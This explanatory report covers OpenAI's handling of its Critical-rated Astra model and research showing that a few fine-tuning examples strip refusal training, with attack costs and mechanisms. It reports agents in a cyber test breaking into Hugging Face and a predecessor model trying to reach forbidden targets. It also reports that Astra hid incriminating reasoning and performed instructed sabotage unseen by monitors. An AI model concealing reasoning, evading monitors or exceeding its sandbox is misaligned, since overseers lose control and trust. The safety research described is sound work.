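Other companies' models can also affect a decision even if OpenAI doesn't formally relax its safeguard requirements. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from those models, among other things. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge lowering the required level of safeguards, but the framework doesn't extend that duty to this ordinary weighing. When OpenAI explained why it could release Astra, it relied on its own safeguards and didn't appeal to what rivals had done.

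### Astra and the rule to halt

OpenAI had not written a Critical standard when it published version 2. It expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but Astra reached it before the update.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on the model that didn't meet new security requirements and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required, though the framework's word is "halt".

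OpenAI had also paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, after agents taking one of its cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. On 28 August it restarted a large training run it had been holding back. It declared on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold and released the model two days later.

Whether this broke the rule depends on when the rule began to apply and what counts as a standard. OpenAI could say that it only suspected Critical capability until 1 September, and that it had specified stronger controls by then. But under the framework, models forecast to reach Critical need additional safeguards during development too, and a standard is worth more if a company writes it before the model exists. Someone who read the rule in 2025 would probably have expected a complete stop followed by a new version of the framework.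 OpenAI instead paused some work, wrote requirements while other work continued, and released the model under version 2.

For research, OpenAI required code written by the models to run in stronger isolation, and designed its networks so that breaking into one part would not be enough to reach the internet. It also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The company also encrypted saved copies of the model and required Astra to pass alignment tests before staff could use it.

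The requirements for release were closer to aims, because OpenAI specified what its safeguards had to prevent but not how reliably. It said that they must robustly prevent malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems, or from carrying out complete attacks on such targets. They must also detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own.

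OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra's most dangerous features. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the launch version would do defensive work, such as checking code for security flaws, but that OpenAI had blocked it from creating exploits. A small group of testers could use the model for advanced work first, with access to follow through Daybreak, the company's programme for trusted security users. Accounts that looked risky got a model that refused a wider range of requests. OpenAI accepted that these measures would hinder honest users, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported its warning that the safeguards might flag legitimate work as misuse.

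The published capability results came from Astra with the access given to trusted users, while the general public got more limited access. The company judged capability and safeguards separately, as version 2 intended. It first rated Astra's capabilities, including its ability to find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. It then argued about what each group of users could get from Astra.

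### The case for releasing Astra

Much of that argument rested on refusals. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the OpenAI system card, attacker programs wrote the jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, which explains some of the gap. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise the test.

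A refusal rate of 91.5% would not be enough by itself for a model at Critical. If each attempt had the same independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%, chance of getting through at least once. Ordinary users will succeed less often, because the test prompts are unusually strong and the system card's jailbreak tests leave out the classifiers that check for misuse in the live service. Attackers who learn from each failure may do better. The case for release therefore depends on the classifiers and account monitoring stopping much of what gets past the refusals. OpenAI described these layers and how it attacked them, but its announcement did not include how often an attacker gets past all of them together, which is the figure closest to the residual risk for a hosted model.

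To assess harm that the model might cause by itself, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in. The model could either work on its task or attack the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but a model that failed 3% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 100 independent trials without a failure. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider the model's awareness of being tested.

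Monitoring, the backstop if the model's training fails, had become less dependable in one respect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes do so without internal monitors catching it. OpenAI released the model anyway, reasoning that its alignment had improved and that monitoring was an additional layer. That may well be right, but alignment and monitoring aren't independent safeguards if a model that becomes badly aligned also becomes better at hiding it.

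The case for releasing OpenAI's next Critical model was different. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported in November that GPT-6 Cyber, which the company built to find and exploit security flaws, would go to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI said that the model had helped to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. A safeguard that refused to write exploits would defeat the model's purpose, so the case for releasing it has to depend heavily on who the customers are. Both models have the same capability rating, but the earlier one depends on refusals and monitoring, while GPT-6 Cyber depends on a customer list. A single post-mitigation score would make that difference hard to see.

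### The unfinished revision

In August 2026 OpenAI promised to "evolve" its *Preparedness Framework* to cover safeguards during training as well as at release. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* described this as a rewrite of the company's core safety document. By 28 September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It was still working on a framework to make this a rule. In mid-November, version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* still appeared to be the latest public version.

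OpenAI's practice has since gone beyond that text. In November the company described three stages in a model's life. During research, the model runs in a sealed environment with no live internet access. It then goes to employees for practical work, and finally to outside users. The model needs a safety review before each move. Researchers rely most on containment and monitoring early on, when they know least about how the model behaves. As access widens, the model's alignment and the controls built into the product matter more.

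Under version 2, most of the scrutiny comes when OpenAI decides whether to release a model. The staged reviews spread that scrutiny over several points, which is useful because a model can do damage before it has any customers, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. They also give OpenAI earlier chances to stop, and it cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back. But the November account is less definite about who decides. It says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these judgements, whereas under version 2 the group is responsible for assessing whether safeguards are sufficient before a deployment. Until OpenAI publishes the revised framework, it isn't clear whether this is a real change or just loose wording.

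OpenAI has also arranged for more outside checking. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would get access to the company's models and internal systems. Apollo will examine whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. If the assessors are free to publish unfavourable findings, this could partly answer the complaint that only OpenAI can tell what is sufficient. But most of the planned work concerns alignment and monitoring, and the article doesn't mention testing whether safeguards survive fine-tuning by a user.

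### Other developers and the EU Code

Anthropic separated the two judgements before OpenAI did, and OpenAI wrote in a note to version 2 that its two reports parallel Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The editions of that policy used in 2024 and 2025 required testers to assume that jailbreaks and stolen weights were possible, and so to test models without the safety training that might hide a capability. If a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic then had to show that its safeguards met a matching standard.

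The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* took a similar approach. It defined critical capability levels as those at which a model might pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. Safeguards were considered afterwards, through a safety case that an internal body had to find adequate before general release.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 was closer to OpenAI's 2023 scorecard. Meta rated a model by how much it would help someone carry out a specified catastrophe. Meta would not release a model rated high until mitigations had reduced the risk to moderate, so safeguards could change the rating itself. Testers also had to consider how Meta planned to release the model, which mattered a great deal because Meta was then giving away its models' weights.

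The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It asks them to elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, and to consider how they distribute the model when choosing safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices line up with the Code and with a Californian law on frontier AI. It covers harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI had dropped from its separate *Preparedness Framework*. It also explains that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, and that only the *Frontier Governance Framework* depends on legal thresholds for the computing power used in training.

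The Code is also more explicit than version 2 about what safeguards must withstand. It calls for safeguards that hold up under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. A developer who follows it therefore has to consider fine-tuning both when measuring what a model can do and when claiming that the model's refusals will last.

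## How a little fine-tuning removes refusal training

Fine-tuning can usually remove refusal training. Meta used about 100,000 examples to make its Llama 2 chat models safe. In late 2023, three groups of researchers undid most of the refusals in models like these and in two of OpenAI's hosted models. They used between 10 and 340 examples and spent at most a few hundred dollars.

### The 2023 experiments

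Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI hosted and let customers fine-tune by uploading examples. They trained both models on a few harmful requests paired with harmful answers, then asked 330 different harmful questions covering 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

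Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, fine-tuned eight open-weight chat models from five organisations on 100 examples each. The models then answered 200 test questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, subjects the researchers had left out of the training examples. Although the training was entirely in English, the share of questions on which Llama-2-13B-Chat broke the rules rose from about 19% in both Chinese and French to 98.5% in Chinese and 92.5% in French.

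Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, removed refusal training from GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, through the company's fine-tuning service. They worked with OpenAI and shared their findings with it. The original GPT-4 complied with four of their 59 test requests, all mild, such as a request for tax advice. The fine-tuned copy complied with 56.

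| Experiment | Model | Examples | Reported effort | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (hosted) | 10 | Under $0.20 | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 10 | 5 updates to the weights | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 | 5 passes through the examples | 0.3% | 80.0% |
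| Yang and colleagues | Eight open-weight models | 100 | 1 hour on one AI processor | 0–25.5% | 98–99.5% |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 (hosted) | 340 | Under $245 | 6.8% | 94.9% |

The percentages in different rows aren't strictly comparable, because each group used a different set of questions and graded the answers differently. Zhan and colleagues, for instance, counted partly harmful answers as harmful. But every row shows the same pattern. Ten fine-tuning examples can't contain the answers to 330 questions on 11 subjects, so GPT-3.5 Turbo must have become more willing to answer harmful questions in general.

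Most of the $245 was spent on preparing the examples. OpenAI hadn't yet set a public price for fine-tuning GPT-4, so Zhan and colleagues estimated that cost at about $63.

Qi and colleagues also found that users can weaken a model's refusals by accident. They fine-tuned the same two models on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. After one pass through Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-answer rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Dolly raised the rates slightly less. These increases are much smaller than those from deliberate attacks, but a customer has no reason to expect them. A company that fine-tunes a model to tutor schoolchildren might test whether it explains fractions well and never check whether it still refuses dangerous requests.

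### Why a few examples are enough

A model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model chooses each one based on the request and everything it has written so far. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that safety training mostly changes the first few of these choices. (Xiangyu Qi of Princeton led both this work and the 2023 study of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama.)

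When Llama-2-7B-Chat received a harmful request, it began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. Even a model without safety training will usually follow such an opening with a refusal, because that is the most natural way to continue. The researchers checked this with base models, which have learned from text but have not yet been trained to behave as assistants. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests. When the researchers started its answer with a short refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. For Google's Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to between 1% and 14%. A developer could therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than to start its answers with a refusal phrase.

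To see whether developers had done this, Qi and colleagues measured how far safety-trained models differ from their base models at each position in an answer. They took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer already written, and had both models read the same text. At position *t*, each model has seen the request and the first *t* − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, and gives every possible next token *v* a probability. Call these probabilities *A*ₜ(*v*) for the safety-trained ("aligned") model and *B*ₜ(*v*) for the base model. The difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

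KL(aligned ‖ base) at position *t* = Σᵥ *A*ₜ(*v*) · log [*A*ₜ(*v*) / *B*ₜ(*v*)]

The sum runs over all possible tokens. The divergence is zero if the two models give identical probabilities, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. Suppose a response can open in only two ways, with a refusal or with compliance. If the base model refuses 10% of the time and the safety-trained model 95% of the time, the divergence is about 2.0 (using natural logarithms). If, later in the response, one model gives two possible words probabilities of 80% and 20% and the other gives them 78% and 22%, the divergence at that point is about 0.001.

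For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer is under way, in other words, the safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would. The effect on the whole answer is easiest to see by splitting its probability in two:

P(harmful answer) = P(first token) × P(rest of the answer, given the first token)

If safety training cuts the first factor to one in a thousand and leaves the second unchanged, harmful answers almost disappear from ordinary tests. But the model is as likely as before to finish a harmful answer once it has started one.

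The fall in divergence isn't conclusive by itself. Other researchers have seen a similar fall in work unrelated to safety, and two competent models tend to agree more when they continue from more of the same text. Better evidence comes from giving the safety-trained model the beginning of a harmful answer and letting it continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful answer 42% of the time after five tokens and 57% after 40. The rate had almost levelled off by then, so safety training may also have some deeper effect, although some of the other answers may have been harmful but not bad enough to get the worst grade.

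Qi and colleagues blame the way developers train models. People who write example refusals put the refusal at the start, because nobody would naturally begin explaining how to make a bomb and then decline. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores answers the model has written. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful beginning, so the developer has few chances to correct what follows one.

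This also explains why fine-tuning works so quickly. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the example answers more likely, and the adjustments are largest for the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. The error for a token is usually measured as −log *p*, where *p* is its probability under the model. A compliant opening token with a probability of 0.001 has an error of 6.9, while a later token with a probability of 0.5 has an error of 0.7. The early updates therefore mostly affect the opening tokens, which are also the ones that safety training mostly changed. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its harmful-answer rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

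They suggest that accidental damage happens in a similar way. Chat models learn to begin ordinary answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas many fine-tuning datasets go straight to the answer. Fine-tuning has to change those openings sharply, which may also weaken refusals, since they too come at the start of an answer. The timing fits this explanation. Llama's harmful-answer rate rose from 1.5% to 14.9% over more than 600 updates on a harmless dataset of database queries, but it had already reached 13.6% by the tenth update.

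### Training that reaches deeper

If shallow training is the problem, deeper training should help. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples in which an answer starts out harmful, for up to 100 tokens, and then switches to a refusal. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on these examples, and on ordinary requests to keep it useful. The retrained model diverged much more from the base model at later positions than before, and it did only slightly worse on a test of general helpfulness. The table compares the retrained model's harmful-answer rates with those of the original chat model.

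| What the researchers did to the model | Original | After deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Added computer-optimised text to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Fine-tuned it to summarise conversations | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuned it on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |

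Deeper training blocked nearly all attacks that supply the start of an answer, as it was designed to do. It also prevented most of the accidental damage from fine-tuning, but a gentler start to fine-tuning did nearly as well. For a model fine-tuned on conversation summaries, the gentler start alone cut the rate of harmful answers from 23.4% to 3.8%. Deeper training helped much less against deliberate fine-tuning, after which the model still gave harmful answers more than half the time.

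Shallow training explains why an attacker needs so few updates, but judging by the last row, it isn't the only reason refusals can be removed. If it were, the deeper version should have resisted much better. Deeper refusals might work better if they were built in from the start. Qi and colleagues had to add them to a finished model because they didn't have Meta's original training data. Still, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defences can at best make the work too burdensome.

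Later research found that the problem persisted but is partly fixable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly safety training suppressed each of the first 128 tokens of unsafe answers. Training the model in stages produced about three times as much total suppression as a standard method, and raised the average between tokens 20 and 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. It also helped models resist attacks that supply the start of an answer. But as the Llama results show, a model can resist those attacks well and still lose its refusal training when fine-tuned.

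*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal activity may still indicate harm long after its choice of words has stopped reflecting it. The researchers interrupted answers partway through, inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and examined the model's internal activity there. A simple classifier could use that activity to tell harmful answers from harmless ones, and the difference became clearer as the answers got longer. The host of a model could use a signal like this to stop an answer midway, but someone running the model at home could leave the check out.

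### Larger and newer models

There is little sign that newer or larger open-weight models resist the removal of their refusal training better than the older Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though developers have had time to improve safety training. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned or otherwise altered 21 models, including members of the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, giving more for answers that were specific and convincing as well as compliant. To exclude attacks that simply broke the model, they counted only altered versions that kept at least 90% of the original model's score on a general knowledge test. For every model, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74.

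Those models had at most about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). In a smaller trial, Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned two larger models on 64 harmful examples. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. Under a second kind of attack, the two Qwen models scored almost the same. These comparisons don't support the idea that size protects a model, though there are too few of them to establish that larger models are easier to alter. Larger models do cost more to fine-tune, which may put off some attackers.

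More training after the base stage didn't consistently help either. After an attack, the finished Qwen3 models generally scored lower than their base versions, while the finished Llama 3 models scored higher. Hossain and colleagues also confirmed that fine-tuning on harmless data still weakens refusals.

Fine-tuning can remove refusals from reasoning models too, though there is less evidence on them. OpenAI's researchers trained the refusals out of gpt-oss, a reasoning model that has a version with about 120 billion parameters. Reasoning before answering might give a model more chances to notice that it should refuse, but fine-tuning can change how the model reasons as well as how it answers. Testing whether reasoning makes refusals harder to remove would require comparing otherwise similar models, with the same attack budget for each.

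### What the host of a model can still do

When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, the provider runs both the training and the fine-tuned model, so it can step in before, during and after training.

Before training starts, a provider can screen the customer's examples, but how well this works depends heavily on the screening tool. In 2023 Qi and colleagues ran 100 plainly harmful examples through three automatic filters, which flagged between 4% and 17% of the requests and between 17% and 27% of the answers. GPT-4, asked to judge the examples against the usage policy, flagged all 100. OpenAI began to block some harmful training prompts after Zhan and colleagues reported their results. Researchers have still evaded providers' screening, including filters that catch openly harmful data. Screening also means reading customers' data, which may be private or commercially sensitive. It can't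 prevent accidental damage, because the examples in those cases are harmless.

The provider can mix its own safety examples into the fine-tuning data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 of these to the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-answer rate after fine-tuning fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. The benefit was smaller for accidental damage. Adding 250 safety examples to the Alpaca dataset lowered the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did not lower it further. In both cases, the model remained less safe than it had been before fine-tuning.

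The provider can also change the training method so that it protects the opening tokens. In their 2024 work, Qi and colleagues multiplied each token's influence on the weights by

*w*ₜ = 2 / (1 + *R*^βₜ)

where *R* is how many times more likely the fine-tuned model has made that token than the original model did, and βₜ sets how strictly the method limits change at position *t*. At the start *R* is 1, so *w*ₜ is 1 and training proceeds normally. The researchers used strict limits for the first five tokens and loose ones after that. Suppose fine-tuning has made a token ten times more likely. With β at 2, a value they used for most of the opening tokens, *w*ₜ falls to about 0.02 and the token has almost no further influence. With β at 0.1, the value for later tokens, *w*ₜ is still about 0.89.

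After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time with this method and 88.9% without it. The model could still learn legitimate tasks, doing almost as well as with normal fine-tuning at summaries and database queries and somewhat worse at school mathematics (37.4% correct instead of 41.7%). Applying the strict limit to every token made the model even safer but reduced its mathematics score to 2.1%. Protecting only five tokens preserved most of the refusals, which is also good evidence for the shallow-training explanation. The method also needed a gentle start to training, without which the harmful-answer rate was 29.1%. It works only where the provider controls the training, since an attacker with the weights would use ordinary fine-tuning.

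After fine-tuning, the provider can test the model on a large set of harmful requests and withhold it if it fails. This is the most direct way to catch accidental damage, because the test can detect weakened refusals whatever the cause. It is less reliable against someone who is trying to pass, because a test finds only the behaviour that its questions trigger.

The provider can then filter and monitor what the customer does with the copy. These controls don't depend on the model's refusals, so they can keep working after fine-tuning has removed them. The provider can also withdraw a model. When people outside OpenAI found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to the previous version. It couldn't do that with gpt-oss because people had already downloaded their own copies. The larger version was drawing more than 3 million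 downloads a month by the time *Open Technical Problems* appeared.

### Restoring answers and adding skill

Fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous by removing its refusals, so that it gives answers it was already able to give, or by teaching it something new. In the earlier formula for a test score, *c*(1 − *r*), removing refusals lowers *r* and teaching the model raises *c*, and either change raises its score on a dangerous task. A model with *c* = 0.4 and *r* = 0.95 scores 2%. If fine-tuning removes the refusals, the score rises to 40% although the model has learned nothing about the subject. If further training raises *c* to 0.6, the score rises another 20 percentage points to 60% because the model has gained new skill.

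In the 2023 experiments, fine-tuning changed little besides the models' refusals. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, Llama-2-13B-Chat's average over six general tests fell only from 55.8 to 55.1. When Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4, its score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 82.0% to 81.3%. They used a weaker open-weight model to write the training answers, yet the fine-tuned GPT-4 produced detailed answers on a subject that open-weight models handled poorly, so the knowledge was probably in GPT-4 already. General tests can miss a change in a narrow skill, but a few hundred examples of mixed misbehaviour are unlikely to add much skill in biology or hacking.

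This limits what a developer can learn from a high harmful-answer rate. The graders in these experiments mostly judged whether the model had complied and whether its answer looked useful, and Qi and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that they hadn't assessed how realistic or serious the harms were. A rate of 90% is strong evidence that *r* has fallen but little evidence about *c*, because a model that knows almost no biology could reach 90% by confidently giving bad advice. Hossain and colleagues found a milder example of *r* and *c* varying separately. After an attack, the finished Llama 3 models scored higher than their base versions even though both refused about equally often, apparently because the finished models' harmful answers were better.

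Adding skill to a model usually takes more work than removing its refusals, because the training material has to contain what the model lacks. An attacker can remove refusals with examples on almost any forbidden subject, and Yang and colleagues did so with examples that left out the subjects they tested. To make the model better at a particular laboratory technique, the attacker needs good material on that technique and a way to test whether the model has learned it. The same is true of any subject the developer filtered out of the original training data.

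A developer can separate the two effects by comparing the fine-tuned copy with a helpful-only model on the same dangerous task. If they score about the same, the attacker has gained only the answers that refusals blocked, which a pre-mitigation rating already covers. If the fine-tuned copy scores clearly higher, the attacker has also made the model more capable at the task, which the pre-mitigation rating does not cover.

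## How developers estimate what the worst fine-tuned variant can do

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. They trained one copy only to stop refusing unsafe requests, and two others to be as capable as possible at biology and at hacking. They called this malicious fine-tuning. Developers of other recent open-weight models had estimated harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about what an attacker could do by altering the model.

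The researchers used a nearly finished version of the larger gpt-oss model. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far from the High threshold in that category and they didn't expect a little extra training to change that.

### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, has good software for reinforcement learning, can collect specialist data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. They also assumed this attacker couldn't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Someone who could would gain much less from the release.

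The attacker might be able to pay for the training run needed to build such a model but would still need the training data, the expertise, and the money for all the experiments that fail first. OpenAI reports that training the larger gpt-oss took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. At $2 an hour, which is only a rough guess at the rental price, the run would have cost about $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum.

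In other ways, OpenAI made generous assumptions about what an attacker would have. The researchers used the company's own reinforcement-learning software, which it also uses to train its reasoning models. They also had unpublished data, including questions about practical laboratory knowledge that OpenAI had written with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy.

A developer could instead assume that attackers know nothing about training models, and skip fine-tuning tests. That is probably true of most people who want to misuse a model, but they can download a copy that someone more skilled has altered. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method and gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively and publishes the new weights. The start-up might mean no harm and have more resources than the attacker OpenAI assumed. OpenAI treated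 this case as outside its threat model, which leaves a gap because the attack budget should depend on who might publish an altered model as well as on who might misuse one.

### Removing refusals and adding skill

Wallace and colleagues removed the model's refusals by continuing its reinforcement learning and rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. After they lightly adjusted the training settings, the model almost never refused and kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

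For the biology copy, the researchers combined this with training to use a web browser, because OpenAI had found that browsing raised biology scores substantially. The model learned to alternate between reasoning, searching and reading what it found. It trained on public biology datasets, OpenAI's own datasets and a new set of flawed laboratory procedures. The researchers made the new set by having o3, a hosted OpenAI reasoning model, insert errors into procedures from the internet. They then trained gpt-oss to find the errors. In early trials, the model had been furthest behind human experts at this kind of task, and METR had recommended more training on it.

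The researchers trained the hacking copy on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, which are competition puzzles where the player breaks into a system or cracks a code to find a hidden piece of text. The copy had standard hacking tools and could browse the web, but they blocked sites that published solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

### The biology results

The researchers compared the biology copy with o3 and three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They used a helpful-only version of o3 to approximate what a skilled attacker could get from the hosted model through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts.

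| Test | What the model has to do | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with rival open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about creating a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about practical know-how | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 |
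| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Clearly higher than all three |

The retrained copy did well on tests of written knowledge and worse on fixing laboratory procedures. On ProtocolQA, it scored below the 54% that an expert at the 80th percentile gets, despite its special training. Wallace and colleagues had the model answer each question many times and took the most common answer, but this didn't improve its scores.

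SecureBio ran four more tests, with less reassuring results. The retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average, and about three to five points better than a version of DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Together, the eight tests support the conclusion that retraining brought gpt-oss close to o3 in biology. The claim that it stayed below o3 is based mostly on OpenAI's own tests.

### Why hacking scores hardly changed

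Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to the removal of refusals and to browsing. Neither helped much with hacking.

The earlier formula, which gives the score of a model with skill *c* and refusal rate *r* as *c*(1 − *r*), explains why removing refusals mattered in one field and not the other. On Gryphon Free Response, removing refusals raised the score from zero to *c*. On the hacking tests, the released model never refused, so its score was already *c* and removing refusals could not raise it.

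The model had a browser for looking up hacking techniques, but it didn't try to do so on 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. The extra hacking practice seemed to raise its score on the professional challenges slightly, but the change was within the margin of error. The model lost track of time limits, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches, which are general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss heavily on such tasks, so it isn't surprising that 264 more puzzles made little difference.

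The researchers also tested the models on five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to chain several steps together. Every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints. Unlike the released model's zero in biology, this score can't be due to refusals, so it is good evidence that the models lacked the skill. OpenAI expected that a human professional could complete all five.

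An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated the share of challenges a model would solve at least once in *k* attempts with the formula

share solved = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt and α allows for the fact that a model tends to fail in the same way repeatedly. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and a model with a 5% chance per attempt would solve 75% of the challenges within about 27 attempts. If α is 0.5, it would need about 730. Fitting the formula to their results, the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. That may be affordable for someone searching public code for flaws on their own computers. Someone attacking a live system would probably be noticed long before the 367th attempt.

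Refusals may still be relevant to other kinds of hacking. A model has little reason to refuse capture-the-flag puzzles, because the competitions are a legitimate hobby, but it might well refuse to attack a named hospital. If a later model had the skill to carry out such an attack, removing its refusals could matter as much as it did in biology.

### The argument for release

OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss by arguing that the retrained model was below the company's High threshold and that the release would add little to what people could already do with other open-weight models.

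OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High threshold, and the retrained gpt-oss was mostly weaker than o3, so it should be below High too. This argument is convincing for hacking, because both models were a long way from completing even simple attacks. It is less convincing for biology, because METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold and reports that it had beaten the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. A great deal therefore depended on how well models did on the fourth test, ProtocolQA.

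ProtocolQA has 108 questions. If a model answers each once and gets about half right, the 95% margin of error is about nine points, so the model could miss the experts' score by a few points through bad luck. OpenAI reduced this problem by creating TroubleshootingBench, on which o3 also fell short of the experts. But METR still didn't know what result would have counted as High. When it asked, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't share them or explain how it chose them. Outsiders can therefore see that the retrained gpt-oss was near o3, but not how far either model was from High.

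The outside review improved the study. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations it received from METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six recommendations that METR considered most urgent. However, OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR didn't assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and removed one passage from its review at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions did not change.

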